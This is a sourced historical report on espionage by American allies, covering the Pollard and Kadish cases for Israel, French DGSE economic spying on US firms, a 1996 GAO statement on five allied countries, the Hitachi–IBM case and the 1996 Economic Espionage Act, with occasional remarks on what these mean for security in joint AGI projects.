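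That summer Pollard travelled to Tel Aviv, where Eitan checked a computerised list of what Pollard had delivered. Eitan promised to deposit $30,000 a year for ten years in a Swiss bank account, after which Pollard would settle in Israel under the name Danny Cohen. Pollard was worried about being caught, because in May the FBI had uncovered the Walker ring, which had sold Navy secrets to the Soviet Union, and government offices had tightened security. When Pollard objected that ten years was too long, Eitan angrily told him he had nothing to worry about and had Yagur give him more money. The Israelis had put nothing in the Swiss account by the time Pollard was arrested.

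### What Israel asked for

Yagur ranked his requests in Paris. The nuclear programmes of the Arab states and Pakistan came first, followed by Arab chemical, biological and other unusual weapons. Soviet air defences, aircraft and missiles were next, which mattered to Israel because Moscow armed its enemies, and then the deployments and readiness of Arab armies. Later requests covered Syrian drones, a missile project shared by Egypt and Argentina, and the health of Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad.

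Eitan and Yagur both asked for the Radio Signal Notation (RASIN) manual of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications. Yagur said that Israel had gained access to the communications of Soviet military advisers in Damascus and needed the manual to find out whether it could decrypt them. He already had the first chapter, and the released parts of the assessment do not explain how Israel got it. Pollard supplied the manual, and Yagur later told him that it had allowed Israel to begin trying to monitor the link between Damascus and Moscow.

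Israel also used Pollard's information in military operations. In June or July 1985 Yagur asked Pollard about the Palestine Liberation Organization's headquarters near Tunis and about Libyan and Tunisian air defences. Israeli aircraft bombed the headquarters on 1 October. Pollard said Yagur told him that Israel had based its plan on his information.

The CIA concluded that Pollard influenced what Israel received more than his handlers did. For example, he volunteered three daily intelligence summaries and eventually delivered roughly 1,500 of these messages. Yagur once chided him for missing a day. Pollard also gave Israel about 800 published documents.

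His handlers also never showed interest in American military plans, capabilities or equipment, and did not ask for American code systems. But Eitan asked for "dirt" on Israeli politicians, information on American intelligence operations against Israel, and the names of the "rats", apparently meaning Israelis who informed Washington. Yagur, standing behind Eitan, shook his head violently, and later told Pollard that obtaining such material would end the operation. If Pollard's story is true, the chief of LAKAM wanted American counterintelligence secrets, and his subordinate discouraged Pollard from collecting them.

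### Arrest, plea and sentence

By the autumn of 1985 the head of Pollard's office had noticed that he was handling large amounts of Middle Eastern material unrelated to his job. On 25 October a colleague reported seeing him leave with classified papers. FBI and Navy agents stopped him outside the building on 18 November and found documents he had no authority to remove. He claimed to be taking them to another agency and then said they were for a journalist who supported Afghan guerrillas.

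During the questioning Pollard telephoned Henderson, whom he had married in August, and used a code word that told her to clear the documents out of their apartment. He also warned Yagur. Pollard's false stories gave Yagur, Sella and Erb time to leave the country. On 21 November the couple sought asylum at the Israeli embassy in Washington. Israeli guards turned them away, and FBI agents arrested Pollard outside. Eitan said in 2014 that he had ordered that Pollard be sent away, and that Pollard had ignored an earlier signal to leave the United States.

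In June 1986 Pollard pleaded guilty to conspiring to deliver national defence information to a foreign government. His wife admitted lesser offences. Prosecutors agreed not to request a life sentence if he cooperated, and he spent months answering investigators' questions. But he also gave the journalist Wolf Blitzer a prison interview without getting the text approved, which broke the agreement. On 4 March 1987 Judge Aubrey Robinson sentenced him to life imprisonment and his wife to five years.

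In its damage assessment, the CIA thought that the judge's view of how serious the spying was had probably been the chief factor in Pollard's life sentence, and that the judge had likely also considered Pollard's breaches of his agreement with the government. The Forward's *CIA Said Jonathan Pollard Cooperated* instead presents the assessment as evidence that the interviews explained the sentence more than the secret documents did. An appeals court later rejected Pollard's challenge by two votes to one, mainly because his original lawyers had missed the deadline for an appeal. The dissenting judge believed that the government had broken its side of the agreement.

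### The CIA's security lessons

Most of the security lessons in the damage assessment were old. The CIA urged officials to complete background checks before granting access to secrets, pass on full personnel files, and pay attention to employees' behaviour. It criticised compartmentation more sharply. Most of what Pollard took had nothing to do with his work, and he often carried large numbers of documents out of the office, which should have made his supervisor and colleagues suspicious much sooner. In an AGI project, the equivalent warning sign would be an engineer repeatedly collecting another team's training methods.

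The agency also argued that polygraph tests deter spies. Eitan had told Pollard to resign rather than take one, and Pollard told investigators that he had been thinking of moving to the State Department's intelligence bureau, partly because it did not require the test. This is good evidence that both men feared the polygraph, though it does not show that the test detects lies reliably.

The CIA also thought Israel should be added to the Attorney General's list of "criteria countries", whose spying American counterintelligence treated as a priority. American agencies had been giving less attention to a country whose officers could easily meet American officials.

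### How much damage did Pollard do?

Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, gave the court the government's main account of the harm. A covering memorandum explained that his declaration ran to 46 pages because officials feared the judge would otherwise assume that disclosures to an ally did little damage. Weinberger argued in *Sentencing Affidavit for Jonathan Pollard* (1987) that secrets given to a friend could do as much harm as those given to an enemy. He reasoned that once documents left American control, nothing obliged the recipient to protect them, and the recipient would probably use them for purposes Washington had not intended. The documents would also reveal what the United States did not know.

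The United States cannot collect all the intelligence it needs, so it exchanges information with other countries. Before sharing a document, officials weigh the expected benefit against the risk and usually remove details that would expose how they obtained it. Weinberger argued that because Pollard gave away uncensored documents, the United States received nothing in return and lost bargaining power in later exchanges. To the best of Weinberger's knowledge, no official had authorised the release of any of them to Israel in full. Pollard admitted to passing enough documents to fill a space six feet by six feet by ten feet.

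In *Defendant Jonathan J. Pollard's Second Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing*, his lawyers replied that the government was describing possible harm, though by then it should have been able to show actual harm. Fifteen months after the arrest, Weinberger had not identified any agents lost, equipment replaced or communications changed. They compared Pollard with Samuel Loring Morison, a Navy analyst who had received two years in prison for giving a magazine satellite photographs of a Soviet ship. They argued that Moscow had learned something new about American satellites from one photograph, so the number of documents was a poor measure of damage.

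In his *Supplemental Declaration of Caspar W. Weinberger, Secretary of Defense*, signed the day before the sentencing, Weinberger wrote that he found it difficult "to conceive of a greater harm to national security". That is hard to accept, since the Walker ring had been selling secrets to the Soviet Union for years. His narrower claim about bargaining power is more plausible, although the defence was right that the government had offered little proof. Most of Weinberger's examples are still secret, so the public cannot fully judge either side's case.

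Pollard's supporters have also questioned Weinberger's motives. In *Letter From Lawrence Korb, Asst. Secretary of Defense*, addressed to Pollard's father, Korb (1990) wrote that Weinberger, his former superior, had "an almost visceral dislike of Israel". But Korb acknowledged that he did not know exactly what Weinberger had told the court. Pollard's lawyers claimed that Weinberger had called a stronger Israel a threat to the balance of power in the Middle East. Weinberger told Israel's ambassador that the lawyers had misquoted and misinterpreted him, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Weinberger Denies Saying Strong Israel Destabilizes Middle East*.

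The covering memorandum to Weinberger's declaration provided a copy for defence lawyers with security clearances, who answered it in detail in their own memorandum. Jewish Journal's *New Weinberger Bombshell* (1999) reported that the judge had formally asked Weinberger for the declaration, but also that the government had nevertheless withheld it from the defence. Lawyers who took on the case later could not see it. Hoffman, in *Korb*, reports that Korb wanted the government to declassify Weinberger's papers. The Pentagon released a heavily censored copy of the declaration in 2012.

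### Did the material reach the Soviet Union?

American officials feared that a Soviet spy inside Israel's government would pass on Pollard's documents, as spies had done in other allied countries. The fear was reasonable, since Israel had arrested one of its own scientists, Marcus Klingberg, as a Soviet spy in 1983. But Klingberg was already in prison when Pollard began spying, so he could not have passed on the material. Pollard's lawyers called the Soviet mole hypothetical and argued that if Israel could not protect stolen documents, the same risk applied to everything Washington gave it legally.

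The journalist Seymour Hersh made a much graver accusation in *The New Yorker* in 1999. He reported that William Casey, the CIA's director until January 1987, had privately said that Israel used Pollard to obtain American war plans against the Soviet Union and passed them to Moscow. Hersh's sources believed that Israel had traded information so that Soviet Jews would be allowed to emigrate.

The CIA's assessment, completed nine months after Casey resigned, weakens that story considerably because it found that the Israelis had never expressed interest in American military plans. Casey's remark also did not reach the public as testimony that anyone could question. Pollard's supporters suspect that officials also blamed him for the loss of American agents in the Soviet Union from 1985 onwards. If so, the officials were wrong, because Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer whom the FBI arrested in 1994,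 had sold the agents' names to Moscow.

The assessment's passage on whether Pollard's material reached other countries is still secret, so the public record cannot rule out a leak. But no released official document shows that anything Pollard took reached the Soviet Union.

### Did Washington withhold what Israel needed?

Pollard's defence was that Washington had denied Israel information crucial to its survival. He told two stories about this, and was the only source for both. He claimed that his supervisor had told American delegates to give the Israelis enough information about a new Soviet weapon to make them paranoid, but not enough to develop a countermeasure. He also said that the CIA had warned Israel of a coming terrorist attack without giving details, that he found a report that the attackers would use a truck with stolen French diplomatic plates, and that his warning allowed Israel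 to stop them.

Washington did withhold information from Israel, as Weinberger's description of its methods makes clear. The dispute is over whether Israel needed it. The CIA believed that Israel could win another war against the Arabs without Pollard's help. Pollard's Israeli handlers evidently found his documents useful, since they raised his pay without being asked, but this doesn't show that the documents were vital. Pollard also could not have known everything that Israel was receiving through official channels, so he was poorly placed to judge what was missing.

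Money also complicates his defence. Pollard said he had intended to repay what Israel gave him, but prosecutors found that he had also given classified economic and political analyses to investment advisers, hoping they would later bring him business. Ronald Olive, who investigated the case for the Navy, alleged that Pollard had passed secrets to South Africa and tried to sell some to Pakistan, but Pollard's guilty plea covered only Israel. His attachment to Israel was real, but it does not explain why he shared secrets with investment advisers.

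### From rogue operation to official agent

Israel first said that Pollard had worked for a rogue operation. Shimon Peres, then prime minister, apologised within days for any spying that had taken place, and the government promised to disband the unit responsible. American officials travelled to Israel to investigate and offered immunity to the Israelis involved in return for full cooperation and the stolen documents. According to Olive, the Israelis initially returned only a few dozen less sensitive papers and concealed Sella's role.

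Washington therefore did not give Sella immunity, and a grand jury indicted him in March 1987. Israel refused to hand him over. It had just appointed him commander of Tel Nof, a major air base, but he resigned after members of Congress threatened to cut aid. Eitan went on to chair Israel Chemicals, a large state-owned company. Israel's treatment of both men is hard to reconcile with its claim that they had run an unauthorised operation against its main ally.

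Israel's official inquiries, which ended in May 1987, did not find that cabinet ministers had been complicit, but criticised several, including the prime minister and the defence minister, for failing to discover and stop the operation. The evidence makes it hard to believe that ministers knew nothing. LAKAM had used an air force colonel, a consular official and an embassy secretary, and Yagur told Pollard that people at the highest levels of government appreciated his material. But Yagur had good reason to flatter his agent, and ministers could have read the intelligence without knowing where it came from. Richelson cites Bruce Riedel, a senior CIA analyst, who thought that an Israeli book on the affair had refuted the claim that the mission was rogue.

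In May 1998, more than twelve years after Pollard's arrest, Israel acknowledged that he had been its agent and had answered to senior LAKAM officials. Benjamin Netanyahu's government was by then seeking his release, and accepting responsibility could make its request more convincing.

### Ben-Ami Kadish

Ben-Ami Kadish, another of Yagur's agents, went undiscovered for even longer. He was a mechanical engineer at Picatinny Arsenal, an Army weapons research centre in New Jersey. Born in Connecticut, he grew up in Palestine under British rule and later served in the American air forces. Between 1979 and 1985 he took classified documents out of the arsenal and let Yagur photograph them.

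Kadish and Yagur kept in touch until shortly before Kadish's arrest. Prosecutors charged Kadish in April 2008, and that December, aged 85, he pleaded guilty to acting as an unregistered agent of Israel. He told the court he had thought he was helping Israel without harming the United States. The judge fined him $50,000 and saw no purpose in sending a frail old man to prison. The judge also found it mysterious that the government had taken 23 years to bring charges.

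The CIA's 1987 finding that Israel never asked for information on American weapons was true of what Yagur wanted from Pollard, but not of everything Yagur collected. The documents he got from Kadish covered American nuclear weapons, a modified F-15 fighter and the Patriot air defence missile. It was natural to ask a naval intelligence analyst about Syria and a weapons engineer about weapons. Investigators who learn what a friendly service wanted from one insider should hesitate to assume that it wanted nothing else.

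Kadish's case also shows how little Israel told Washington after Pollard's arrest. Yagur had been Kadish's handler, and Israel had agreed to cooperate fully with the Pollard inquiry, but the United States did not charge Kadish for another two decades.

### Release, and the price of the affair

Israeli leaders repeatedly asked American presidents to free Pollard. Yitzhak Rabin appealed to Bill Clinton in 1993, and Clinton's defence secretary, Les Aspin, opposed the request. Aspin cited the damage, the need to control what foreign governments learned, and Pollard's alleged inclusion of classified information in letters from prison. In October 1998 Netanyahu raised the matter at peace talks with the Palestinians at Wye River in Maryland. George Tenet, the CIA's director, threatened to resign if Clinton agreed, and Clinton refused. (Richelson's collection dates this threat to 2006, but Tenet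 had left the CIA in 2004.)

Pollard left prison on parole on 20 November 2015, after thirty years. He had to wear an electronic monitor, observe a curfew and stay in the United States. The parole ended five years later, and on 30 December 2020 he moved to Israel, where Netanyahu greeted him at the airport.

The Pollard affair harmed the intelligence relationship between the two countries more than the alliance. Ram Ben Barak, a former deputy head of Mossad, said it made Americans suspect for years that Pollard had not been the only spy, a suspicion the Kadish case later confirmed. He considered the damage far greater than the value of the intelligence. According to J., a Jewish newspaper in San Francisco, an American government statement before the sentencing had also predicted trouble with Arab allies. Pollard's lawyers pointed out that little such trouble had appeared by early 1987.

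The affair also revived accusations of divided loyalty against American Jews, whose leaders pressed Israel to investigate who had approved the operation. Yet the United States found Israel too useful to punish severely. It kept sending aid and, in the year Pollard was sentenced, made Israel a major non-NATO ally, a status that gives a country easier access to American military equipment and research.

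Donald Trump pardoned Sella on 20 January 2021, the last day of his first term. The White House announced that Israel had requested the pardon and issued a full apology. That September, Israel promoted Sella to brigadier general, the rank he had been about to receive in 1987. An Israeli officer considering a similar operation inside a joint AGI project would know that Israel eventually honoured the officer who recruited Pollard, although the United States had imprisoned Pollard himself.

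## French economic intelligence and the 1996 account of spying by five allies

While Israel wanted Pollard's documents mainly to prepare for war with its neighbours, France was collecting American secrets in the same years largely to help its companies compete. Its foreign intelligence service, the Direction générale de la sécurité extérieure (DGSE), recruited employees of American firms, searched travellers' hotel rooms and reportedly intercepted business messages. It passed some of what it learned to French manufacturers, several of them state-owned. No DGSE officer stood trial for this in the United States, so the record consists mostly of press reports and official statements, but two former heads of the service have publicly defended the practice.

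### Recruits inside American companies

In 1990 the French magazine L'Express reported that the DGSE had recruited spies in the European branches of IBM, Texas Instruments and other American electronics firms. American investigators had found the evidence in late 1989. According to Time's *When Friends Become Moles*, American officials believed that the service was giving research and marketing secrets to Compagnie des Machines Bull, a struggling computer maker that the French government largely owned. The FBI and the CIA sent a joint team to Paris to tell the French they had uncovered the scheme.

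*Corporate Targets* (Carley 1991), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that an official at Texas Instruments' European headquarters near Nice had been supplying French intelligence with unusually sensitive technical information. Two American government officials confirmed this. According to L'Express, FBI agents questioned French employees of both companies while they were visiting the United States. When some denied everything, the agents described what they had passed on and where they had met French officers. The employees then confessed, and their companies fired them. Bull said its management knew of no such data reaching the company, and it repeatedly denied spying on IBM. The French embassy in Washington declined to comment.

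A third company, Corning, appears in the GAO's 1992 testimony to a House subcommittee. Citing published reports, the GAO's Milton Socolar described a French employee of Corning in France who sold secrets about the company's latest optical fibre to the DGSE, which then allegedly gave them to a French competitor.

In a Paris episode of the IBM case, a French member of the company's security staff found a hidden transmitter in the office of the president of IBM France within about fifteen minutes of entering it. IBM's Americans first blamed a competitor. They later concluded that the man worked for French intelligence and had staged the discovery to win their trust. Carley's source for this was an American familiar with the case, and IBM would not discuss it.

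Unlike Pollard, these recruits were not betraying their own country. The security director of one American company told Carley that French intelligence officers regularly visited its French employees, especially those who had served in the military, and appealed to their patriotism. An engineer in Nice who agreed to help was betraying his employer but could still think of himself as a loyal citizen.

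France also had ways to place people inside companies in the United States. Young Frenchmen could work abroad for the Foreign Ministry instead of doing military service, and Statewatch's *France* describes offers of military deferment to graduate students who found jobs with high-technology American firms. Nolan's *French Espionage* describes the case of Marc Goldberg, an engineer who came to the United States under the ministry's programme. He worked first for an American subsidiary of Thomson-CSF, a state-controlled French electronics group, and then for Renaissance Software, a Palo Alto firm of about twenty people that wrote risk-management programs for banks.

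In the summer of 1990 Goldberg resigned and began coming to the office at odd hours. The company's president set up software to record activity on its computers, and the next day it recorded him copying the source code. He had also photocopied confidential papers unrelated to his work. Police arrested him that night at San Francisco airport as he tried to board a flight to Paris. The French consul tried to get the charges dropped, and the embassy sent a note to the State Department. Goldberg pleaded guilty to two felonies in March 1991. The judge suspended his one-year jail sentence and ordered 1,000 hours of community service.

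The plea proves that Goldberg stole from his employer, but the French government's role is less certain. Nolan writes that France paid Goldberg throughout his stay and that he filed monthly reports on Renaissance's products and plans. A consulate official denied that the French government was involved. Nolan, whose firm sells counterintelligence services to companies, infers an official operation mainly from Goldberg's career and the diplomats' unusual interest in the case. The monthly reports are the strongest evidence, because an ordinary foreign employee would not have to tell his government about his employer's products.

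### Hotel rooms and intercepted messages

French intelligence could also copy what visitors brought to Paris. Some time before 1981, an American sales team offered Air France a device to improve its aircraft. The team had made only five copies of a document describing the technology, the costs and its negotiating strategy, but an Air France official's questions showed that he knew what was in it. He admitted having read it and returned a copy, and notes on that copy showed that it had been made from the team leader's. The American company's security director told Carley that a hotel maid working for French intelligence had taken the document while the leader was out for the evening. Air France did not respond to Carley's requests for comment.

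Such stories were common enough that the State Department's advisory council on overseas security told companies to expect searches. *French spies shop for trade secrets* (Doyle, 1993) reported the council's advice to assume that French agents would photocopy papers left in hotel rooms and listen to conversations. Travellers also heard warnings about microphones in Air France's first-class cabins, but these were unproven.

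Interception is harder to document because the victim still has the message. Nolan writes that France listened to telecommunications from government posts on mountaintops, but he gives no example of a message it obtained this way. Current and former American officials told Carley that several foreign services were intercepting American companies' telexes, faxes and calls. The construction machinery maker Caterpillar began encoding its overseas messages after its rivals' bids came suspiciously close to its own. The company had no hard evidence, and Carley does not report that it suspected France.

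In one alleged French operation in Houston, a guard saw two men take bags of rubbish from outside an executive's home and throw them into a van. The licence number led to the French consulate. Bernard Guillet, the consul general, said that he and an assistant had been collecting grass cuttings to fill a hole dug for a swimming pool. He called suspicions of espionage "ridiculous", and the FBI found no violation of American law. The case shows that this kind of collection could be legal even when officials were sure of its purpose.

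### Marion's defence

Pierre Marion, who ran the DGSE in the early 1980s, acknowledged on American television in 1991 that he had directed his service to collect economic information from the United States. He said France needed this to keep up with international commerce and technology. Nolan quotes him as saying that "while we are allies in defense matters, we are also economic competitors in the ...". According to Socolar, Marion said the service had compiled a secret dossier on American and Soviet proposals to sell fighter aircraft to India. The maker of the French Mirage jet then used it to win the billion-dollar contract.

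Claude Silberzahn, who led the DGSE from 1989 to 1993, gave a similar defence in a German television interview. Karacs (1996), in *France spied on commercial rivals*, quotes him as saying that the secret services of all the big democracies spy for economic purposes. He said the French state was an entrepreneur as well as a lawmaker, and that for decades it had regulated the market while supplying its companies with intelligence. Freeh, the FBI's director, repeated this remark to Congress the following month without naming the speaker.

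Marion's argument is partly reasonable, since France's promise to help defend its allies did not oblige it to lose contracts to them. But his distinction between defence and trade does not match what his service collected. The aerospace targets in a French list that leaked in 1993 included American strategic missiles, a military communications satellite and the antimissile research programme known as Star Wars. France sold weapons abroad, so the same secrets served its exports and its armed forces. An ally that limited its spying to commercial competition would still have taken secrets that the United States classified for military reasons.

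### The target list of 1993

The list, a 21-page French document, set out what intelligence officers should collect in the United States. It reached the CIA and the Knight-Ridder news service in the spring of 1993. According to Doyle's *Business spy war erupts between US and France*, it named 49 high-technology companies, 24 financial firms, and American officials who handled trade talks. One of these officials was Carla Hills, the former chief American trade negotiator, who told reporters that she had taken her briefcase even to dinner during negotiations with the Europeans.

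The requests were specific. Officers were to learn how Bell planned to work with the British firm Westland to market the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. They were also to find out about General Dynamics' launch rockets, which competed with Europe's Ariane, and about Wall Street banks' plans to invest in Europe. For high-definition television, they were to get the names of the companies and officials involved, which would help an officer choose whom to approach.

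French officials did not dispute that the document was genuine, but said its facts were out of date. They said that William Webster, then head of the CIA, met Silberzahn in January 1990 and that the two agreed their services would stop spying on each other's governmental and commercial secrets. Gerard Burke, a former NSA official, dated the list to 1990, which would put it around the time of the agreement. It is therefore unclear whether the list shows France breaking its promise or only what it had been doing before.

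American intelligence sources gave Doyle better evidence of a breach. They said the FBI had recently caught two French officials trying to steal information about the Osprey, and that Paris had recalled both after American protests. If this is accurate, the agreement lasted about three years at most. Like the American understanding with Israel in 1951, it seems to have had no published text and no means of enforcement except complaints.

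Hughes Aircraft, whose HS601 satellite was a high priority on the list, withdrew from the Paris Air Show of June 1993. Its chairman, Michael Armstrong, called the CIA's warning "the last straw". Hughes had another grievance, since it had recently lost a satellite contract with Arab countries, worth about $260 million, to French competitors, though nobody showed that spying had decided the contract. Several other American aerospace firms also stayed away or sent smaller displays, according to Nolan. The spying had therefore hurt France's own trade fair, and the information was perhaps not worth the trouble. Vincent Cannistraro, a retired CIA official, told Doyle that the DGSE could have found almost everything it sought in trade publications.

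### The Americans caught in Paris

In February 1995 France accused the United States of economic espionage. Le Monde reported on 22 February that the government had asked five Americans to leave, four of them diplomats and one believed to be the CIA's station chief. *French expel Americans for spying* (Dejevsky, 1995) describes French counterintelligence's charges that the Americans had tried to recruit French officials and wanted information on space, arms, biotechnology, and France's policy towards television and telecommunications. That policy had been a main point of dispute in the 1993 world trade talks because France wanted to limit imports of American programmes.

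The most detailed account concerns Henri Plagnol, a civil servant who briefly advised Prime Minister Edouard Balladur. *Resentment Over U.S.-French Spy Flap Could Last Years* (Drozdiak, 1995) summarises the French counterintelligence report quoted in newspapers. At a reception, Plagnol met a woman who said she was the public relations officer of a Dallas foundation, and she paid him about $400 for a five-page paper on France and NATO. After French counterintelligence told him that she worked for the CIA, he agreed to act as a double agent. He reportedly received $1,000 in cash at each of several hotel meetings, where CIA analysts questioned him on subjects such as Balladur's plans to run for president. Plagnol said that everything he told them was available in the newspapers.

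The State Department called the charges "unwarranted", and the American embassy publicly contradicted Charles Pasqua, the interior minister, according to The Independent's *US accuses Pasqua of lying over spy leak*. But an American official told Reuters that he understood the story to be substantially true. Eight months later, the Los Angeles Times' *Downplayed by CIA, Paris Incident Has Wide Impact* (1995) cited unnamed sources who said that at least part of the operation was meant to find out France's negotiating position about television. French officers had identified a part-time contract employee and followed her to four CIA officers at the embassy.

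Pasqua had political reasons to publicise the affair. He was under pressure over a telephone-tapping scandal, and he supported Balladur's campaign for the presidency. French newspapers and officials suspected that one of his aides had leaked the story. The aide was probably Guillet, since Drozdiak describes him as a former diplomat in Houston who had once been caught going through a neighbour's rubbish.

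France may also have been angry about lost sales. *Why the French Expelled Those Five Americans*, a column in the Christian Science Monitor, said the CIA had discovered French bribes behind a $6 billion arms deal with Saudi Arabia and a $1.4 billion radar contract in Brazil. President Clinton telephoned the Saudi king about the arms deal. Boeing and McDonnell Douglas got the Saudi business, and Raytheon got the Brazilian contract.

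American officials insisted that their intelligence gathering was different from France's. Robert Gates, as CIA director, had said in 1992 that American intelligence would not engage in industrial espionage. His successor, James Woolsey, said that the agency looked for unfair practices by foreign governments and companies. Exposing a bribe is different from giving a rival's designs to a national champion, though the difference is less obvious to the company that loses the contract. Spying on a friend's trade negotiators does not fit Woolsey's description. Balladur played down the dispute, saying that such events "occur regularly on both sides of the Atlantic" (Los Angeles Times, 1995).

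The harm from the exposure outweighed the benefits of the spying. According to the newspaper's sources, the CIA suspended virtually all its operations in France for a time, which probably made it harder to follow terrorists and arms dealers there. Officials on both sides told Drozdiak that serious intelligence cooperation might take years to recover. That cooperation had recently helped France capture the terrorist Carlos the Jackal.

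### Five allies, identified by letter

A year after the Paris affair, Congress received the broadest official account of spying by American allies. The GAO had been studying foreign-owned companies that did classified work for the Pentagon, and it published *Defense Industrial Security* (1996), an unclassified version of an earlier secret report. David Cooper of the GAO then submitted a statement to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 28 February 1996, relying on information from American intelligence agencies and a classified 1994 report. He named no countries, so the identities in the last column below come from a note of rumours attached to one online copy of his statement.

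| Country | Motive | Method | Rumoured identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Build up its arms industry; sell or trade the information for money, political alliances and other sources of arms | Covert collection by the state, through observation, elicitation and theft | Israel |
| B | Keep its arms industry self-sufficient, which requires exports | Recruitment and technical operations modernised from the Cold War | France |
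| C | Better weapons for its own forces and for export | Its intelligence service helps industry, but less actively than Country B's | Germany |
| D | Commercial advantage for its companies | Private companies collect, and the government obtains much of the result | Japan |
| E | Not given | No known spying on the United States; a plan in 1991 for more "semi-overt" collection | Unknown |

There is much better evidence than the note that Country A is Israel. Cooper said the organisation responsible for Country A's scientific intelligence had paid an American government employee, which matches LAKAM and Pollard. He also said Country A's agents had allegedly stolen design plans for a classified reconnaissance system, and that the plans reportedly went to one of the country's defence contractors. Four years earlier, Socolar had described what appears to be the same case and named the company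 as Recon Optical and the country as Israel.

Freeh described that case in detail on the day of Cooper's statement, without naming Israel. In October 1984 Recon, which made surveillance cameras near Chicago, signed a $40 million contract to design a top-secret airborne camera for a foreign intelligence service. The contract allowed three of the customer's air force officers to work in the plant. After disputes over costs, Recon stopped work in May 1986 and dismissed the officers. Security guards caught them carrying out boxes of documents, some of which described plans to steal the company's technology. The officers had been sending drawings to a company in their home country throughout the project. *Israel's Economic Espionage in the United States* (1998), an article in a journal critical of Israel, reports that the officers took 50,000 pages, and that arbitrators called the acts "perfidious"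 and ordered Israel to pay Recon $3 million.

The officers needed no false identity or American recruit, because the contract had put them in the building. Israel was paying for the camera and would have received it when it was finished. It apparently wanted to be able to make the next one without Recon.

Cooper also wrote that citizens of Country A were caught stealing technology for making gun tubes. This resembles the case of NAPCO, a Connecticut company. According to the 1998 article, NAPCO worked with Israeli agents to export a process for plating the inside of tank gun barrels, pleaded guilty to breaking export law and paid a $750,000 fine. Cooper's other examples are less certain. For instance, he wrote that Country A was "suspected" of targeting aircraft electronics and missile test data.

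Country B's foreign service had recruited agents at the European offices of three American computer and electronics firms, on behalf of a struggling company that also owned an American business with classified Pentagon contracts. Bull, which had taken over the computer business of the American firm Honeywell, fits this description. IBM and Texas Instruments were almost certainly two of the three firms. Many accounts name Corning as the third, but its secrets reportedly went to an optical fibre maker, not to Bull. Cooper dated Country B's campaign to the 1960s, when, according to Nolan, de Gaulle authorised French economic intelligence.

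Cooper added that Country B's service sought technology rather than war plans, and that officials had investigated the country's companies over stealth coatings and missile software. Some of those companies had also bought, or tried to buy, American defence firms that Country B was targeting for espionage. Buying a company is legal and gives the buyer access to far more than a spy could steal. The United States therefore requires foreign-owned contractors to accept arrangements, such as American trustees or directors, meant to keep the owners away from classified work. The GAO's main report found weaknesses in those arrangements.

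The case against Country C, rumoured to be Germany, was thin. Cooper's only example was a firm that wanted Star Wars work in the late 1980s and got help from its country's intelligence service in obtaining the technology. He did not describe the help or say whether anybody had broken the law.

Country E mattered because technology was being diverted from there to other countries. Officials had discovered large losses in the early 1990s, and the small government staff responsible for industrial security often gave way when its rules conflicted with business interests. The intelligence agency that Cooper cited expected the country to need several years to eliminate the diversion networks. Country E's government may have wanted to protect American secrets, but it had not assigned enough people to the job or given them enough authority. This description could apply to several European countries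 at the time.

### Japan and the Hitachi case

Japan is the obvious candidate for Country D. Country D's government obtained information that its companies collected abroad, which occasionally included classified foreign documents. Cooper wrote that Country D's employees had been quite successful at cultivating Americans with access to secrets. He mentioned investigations into attempts to obtain hydrogen rocket fuel and torpedo motors and export them illegally through intermediaries.

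The best-documented Japanese case involves computers. Hitachi made machines that could run IBM's software, so it had to copy each new IBM design as soon as possible. According to Tucker's *The Federal Government's War on Economic Espionage*, an IBM employee stole some of the Adirondack Workbooks, a set of technical specifications and plans, in 1980 and sold them to Hitachi. Hitachi wanted the rest, and the FBI and IBM set up a sting that ended in criminal charges in 1982. Hitachi employees pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport stolen IBM property, but none went to prison. Socolar described the property as design documents and components for every major part of IBM's newest and most powerful computers. Hitachi also paid IBM a settlement rumoured to be $300 million.

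The two accounts disagree about the Japanese government's role. Tucker, drawing on Peter Schweizer's 1993 book *Friendly Spies*, writes that the investigation revealed the government's involvement, because it let the conspirators use diplomatic cables and the Japanese consulate. Socolar used the same case as his example of a theft with an uncertain sponsor. The guilty pleas establish that a company committed theft, but they do not settle the government's role. If officials only carried messages for Hitachi, they helped with the spying but did not order it.

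American agencies disagreed about Japan more generally. In 1996 the Senate Intelligence Committee released a CIA report that listed the governments extensively engaged in economic espionage against the United States. According to J., this was the first time the CIA had named Israel and France in the public record, alongside China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. Japan was not on the list, and Tucker reports that the CIA thought Japanese efforts consisted largely of legal research and hiring well-placed consultants. A spokesman for the Israeli embassy denied that Israel was spying in or against the United States and called the charge a recycled story. Pollard had pleaded guilty to spying for Israel ten years earlier, though his case concerned military intelligence and not trade.

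Nobody knew how much economic espionage cost the United States. Estimates of annual losses in Tucker's sources range from $2 billion to $260 billion, and neither the FBI nor the intelligence agencies had studied the question systematically. Gates warned Congress in 1992 that some friendly countries cooperated with the United States in diplomacy while spying on it as adversaries, but the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that he could offer no proof of a growing trend among advanced industrial nations. A Silicon Valley prosecutor who specialised in high-technology crime said that economic espionage did not exist. The intelligence services also needed new work after the Cold War, which gave them a reason to describe the threat as large. But companies rarely reported thefts, because publicity could frighten investors and customers.

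### The Economic Espionage Act of 1996

Freeh told Congress in 1996 that the FBI was investigating economic espionage connected with 23 countries. In his May testimony he said that some of them saw no contradiction between being military allies of the United States and using their intelligence services to target its technology. The number of FBI cases had doubled since 1994, but Freeh attributed this mainly to changes in the bureau's own programme, so the increase does not show that spying had doubled.

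His main complaint was that existing law did not treat the copying of information as theft. Prosecutors relied on statutes against mail fraud, wire fraud and the movement of stolen goods between states, and a federal appeals court had held that the last of these covered only physical goods. Freeh gave three examples of cases that failed as a result:

- Former employees of an American corporation were selling its technology to a foreign power. A prosecutor refused to let the FBI record a suspect's conversations and described the conduct as competitive business practice.
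- An American manufacturer licensed the design of a military vehicle to a foreign company, and a second foreign company soon displayed what was essentially a copy. The Justice Department replied that federal theft law required the theft of physical property.
- A broker paid employees of an American company for details of its bid on a construction project and sold them to two foreign firms. American prosecutors declined to charge him, although a British court imprisoned two other brokers over the same project.

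Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act that October, making it a federal crime to steal, copy or knowingly receive a trade secret. Theft of trade secrets for commercial gain carries up to ten years in prison. The maximum is fifteen years for economic espionage, in which the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or an organisation that such a government controls or sponsors. Like the Espionage Act, the statute makes no exception for allies. It covers intangible information, including methods, programs and code, provided the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. It would therefore normally protect a private AI company's training methods, which might fall outside the Espionage Act.

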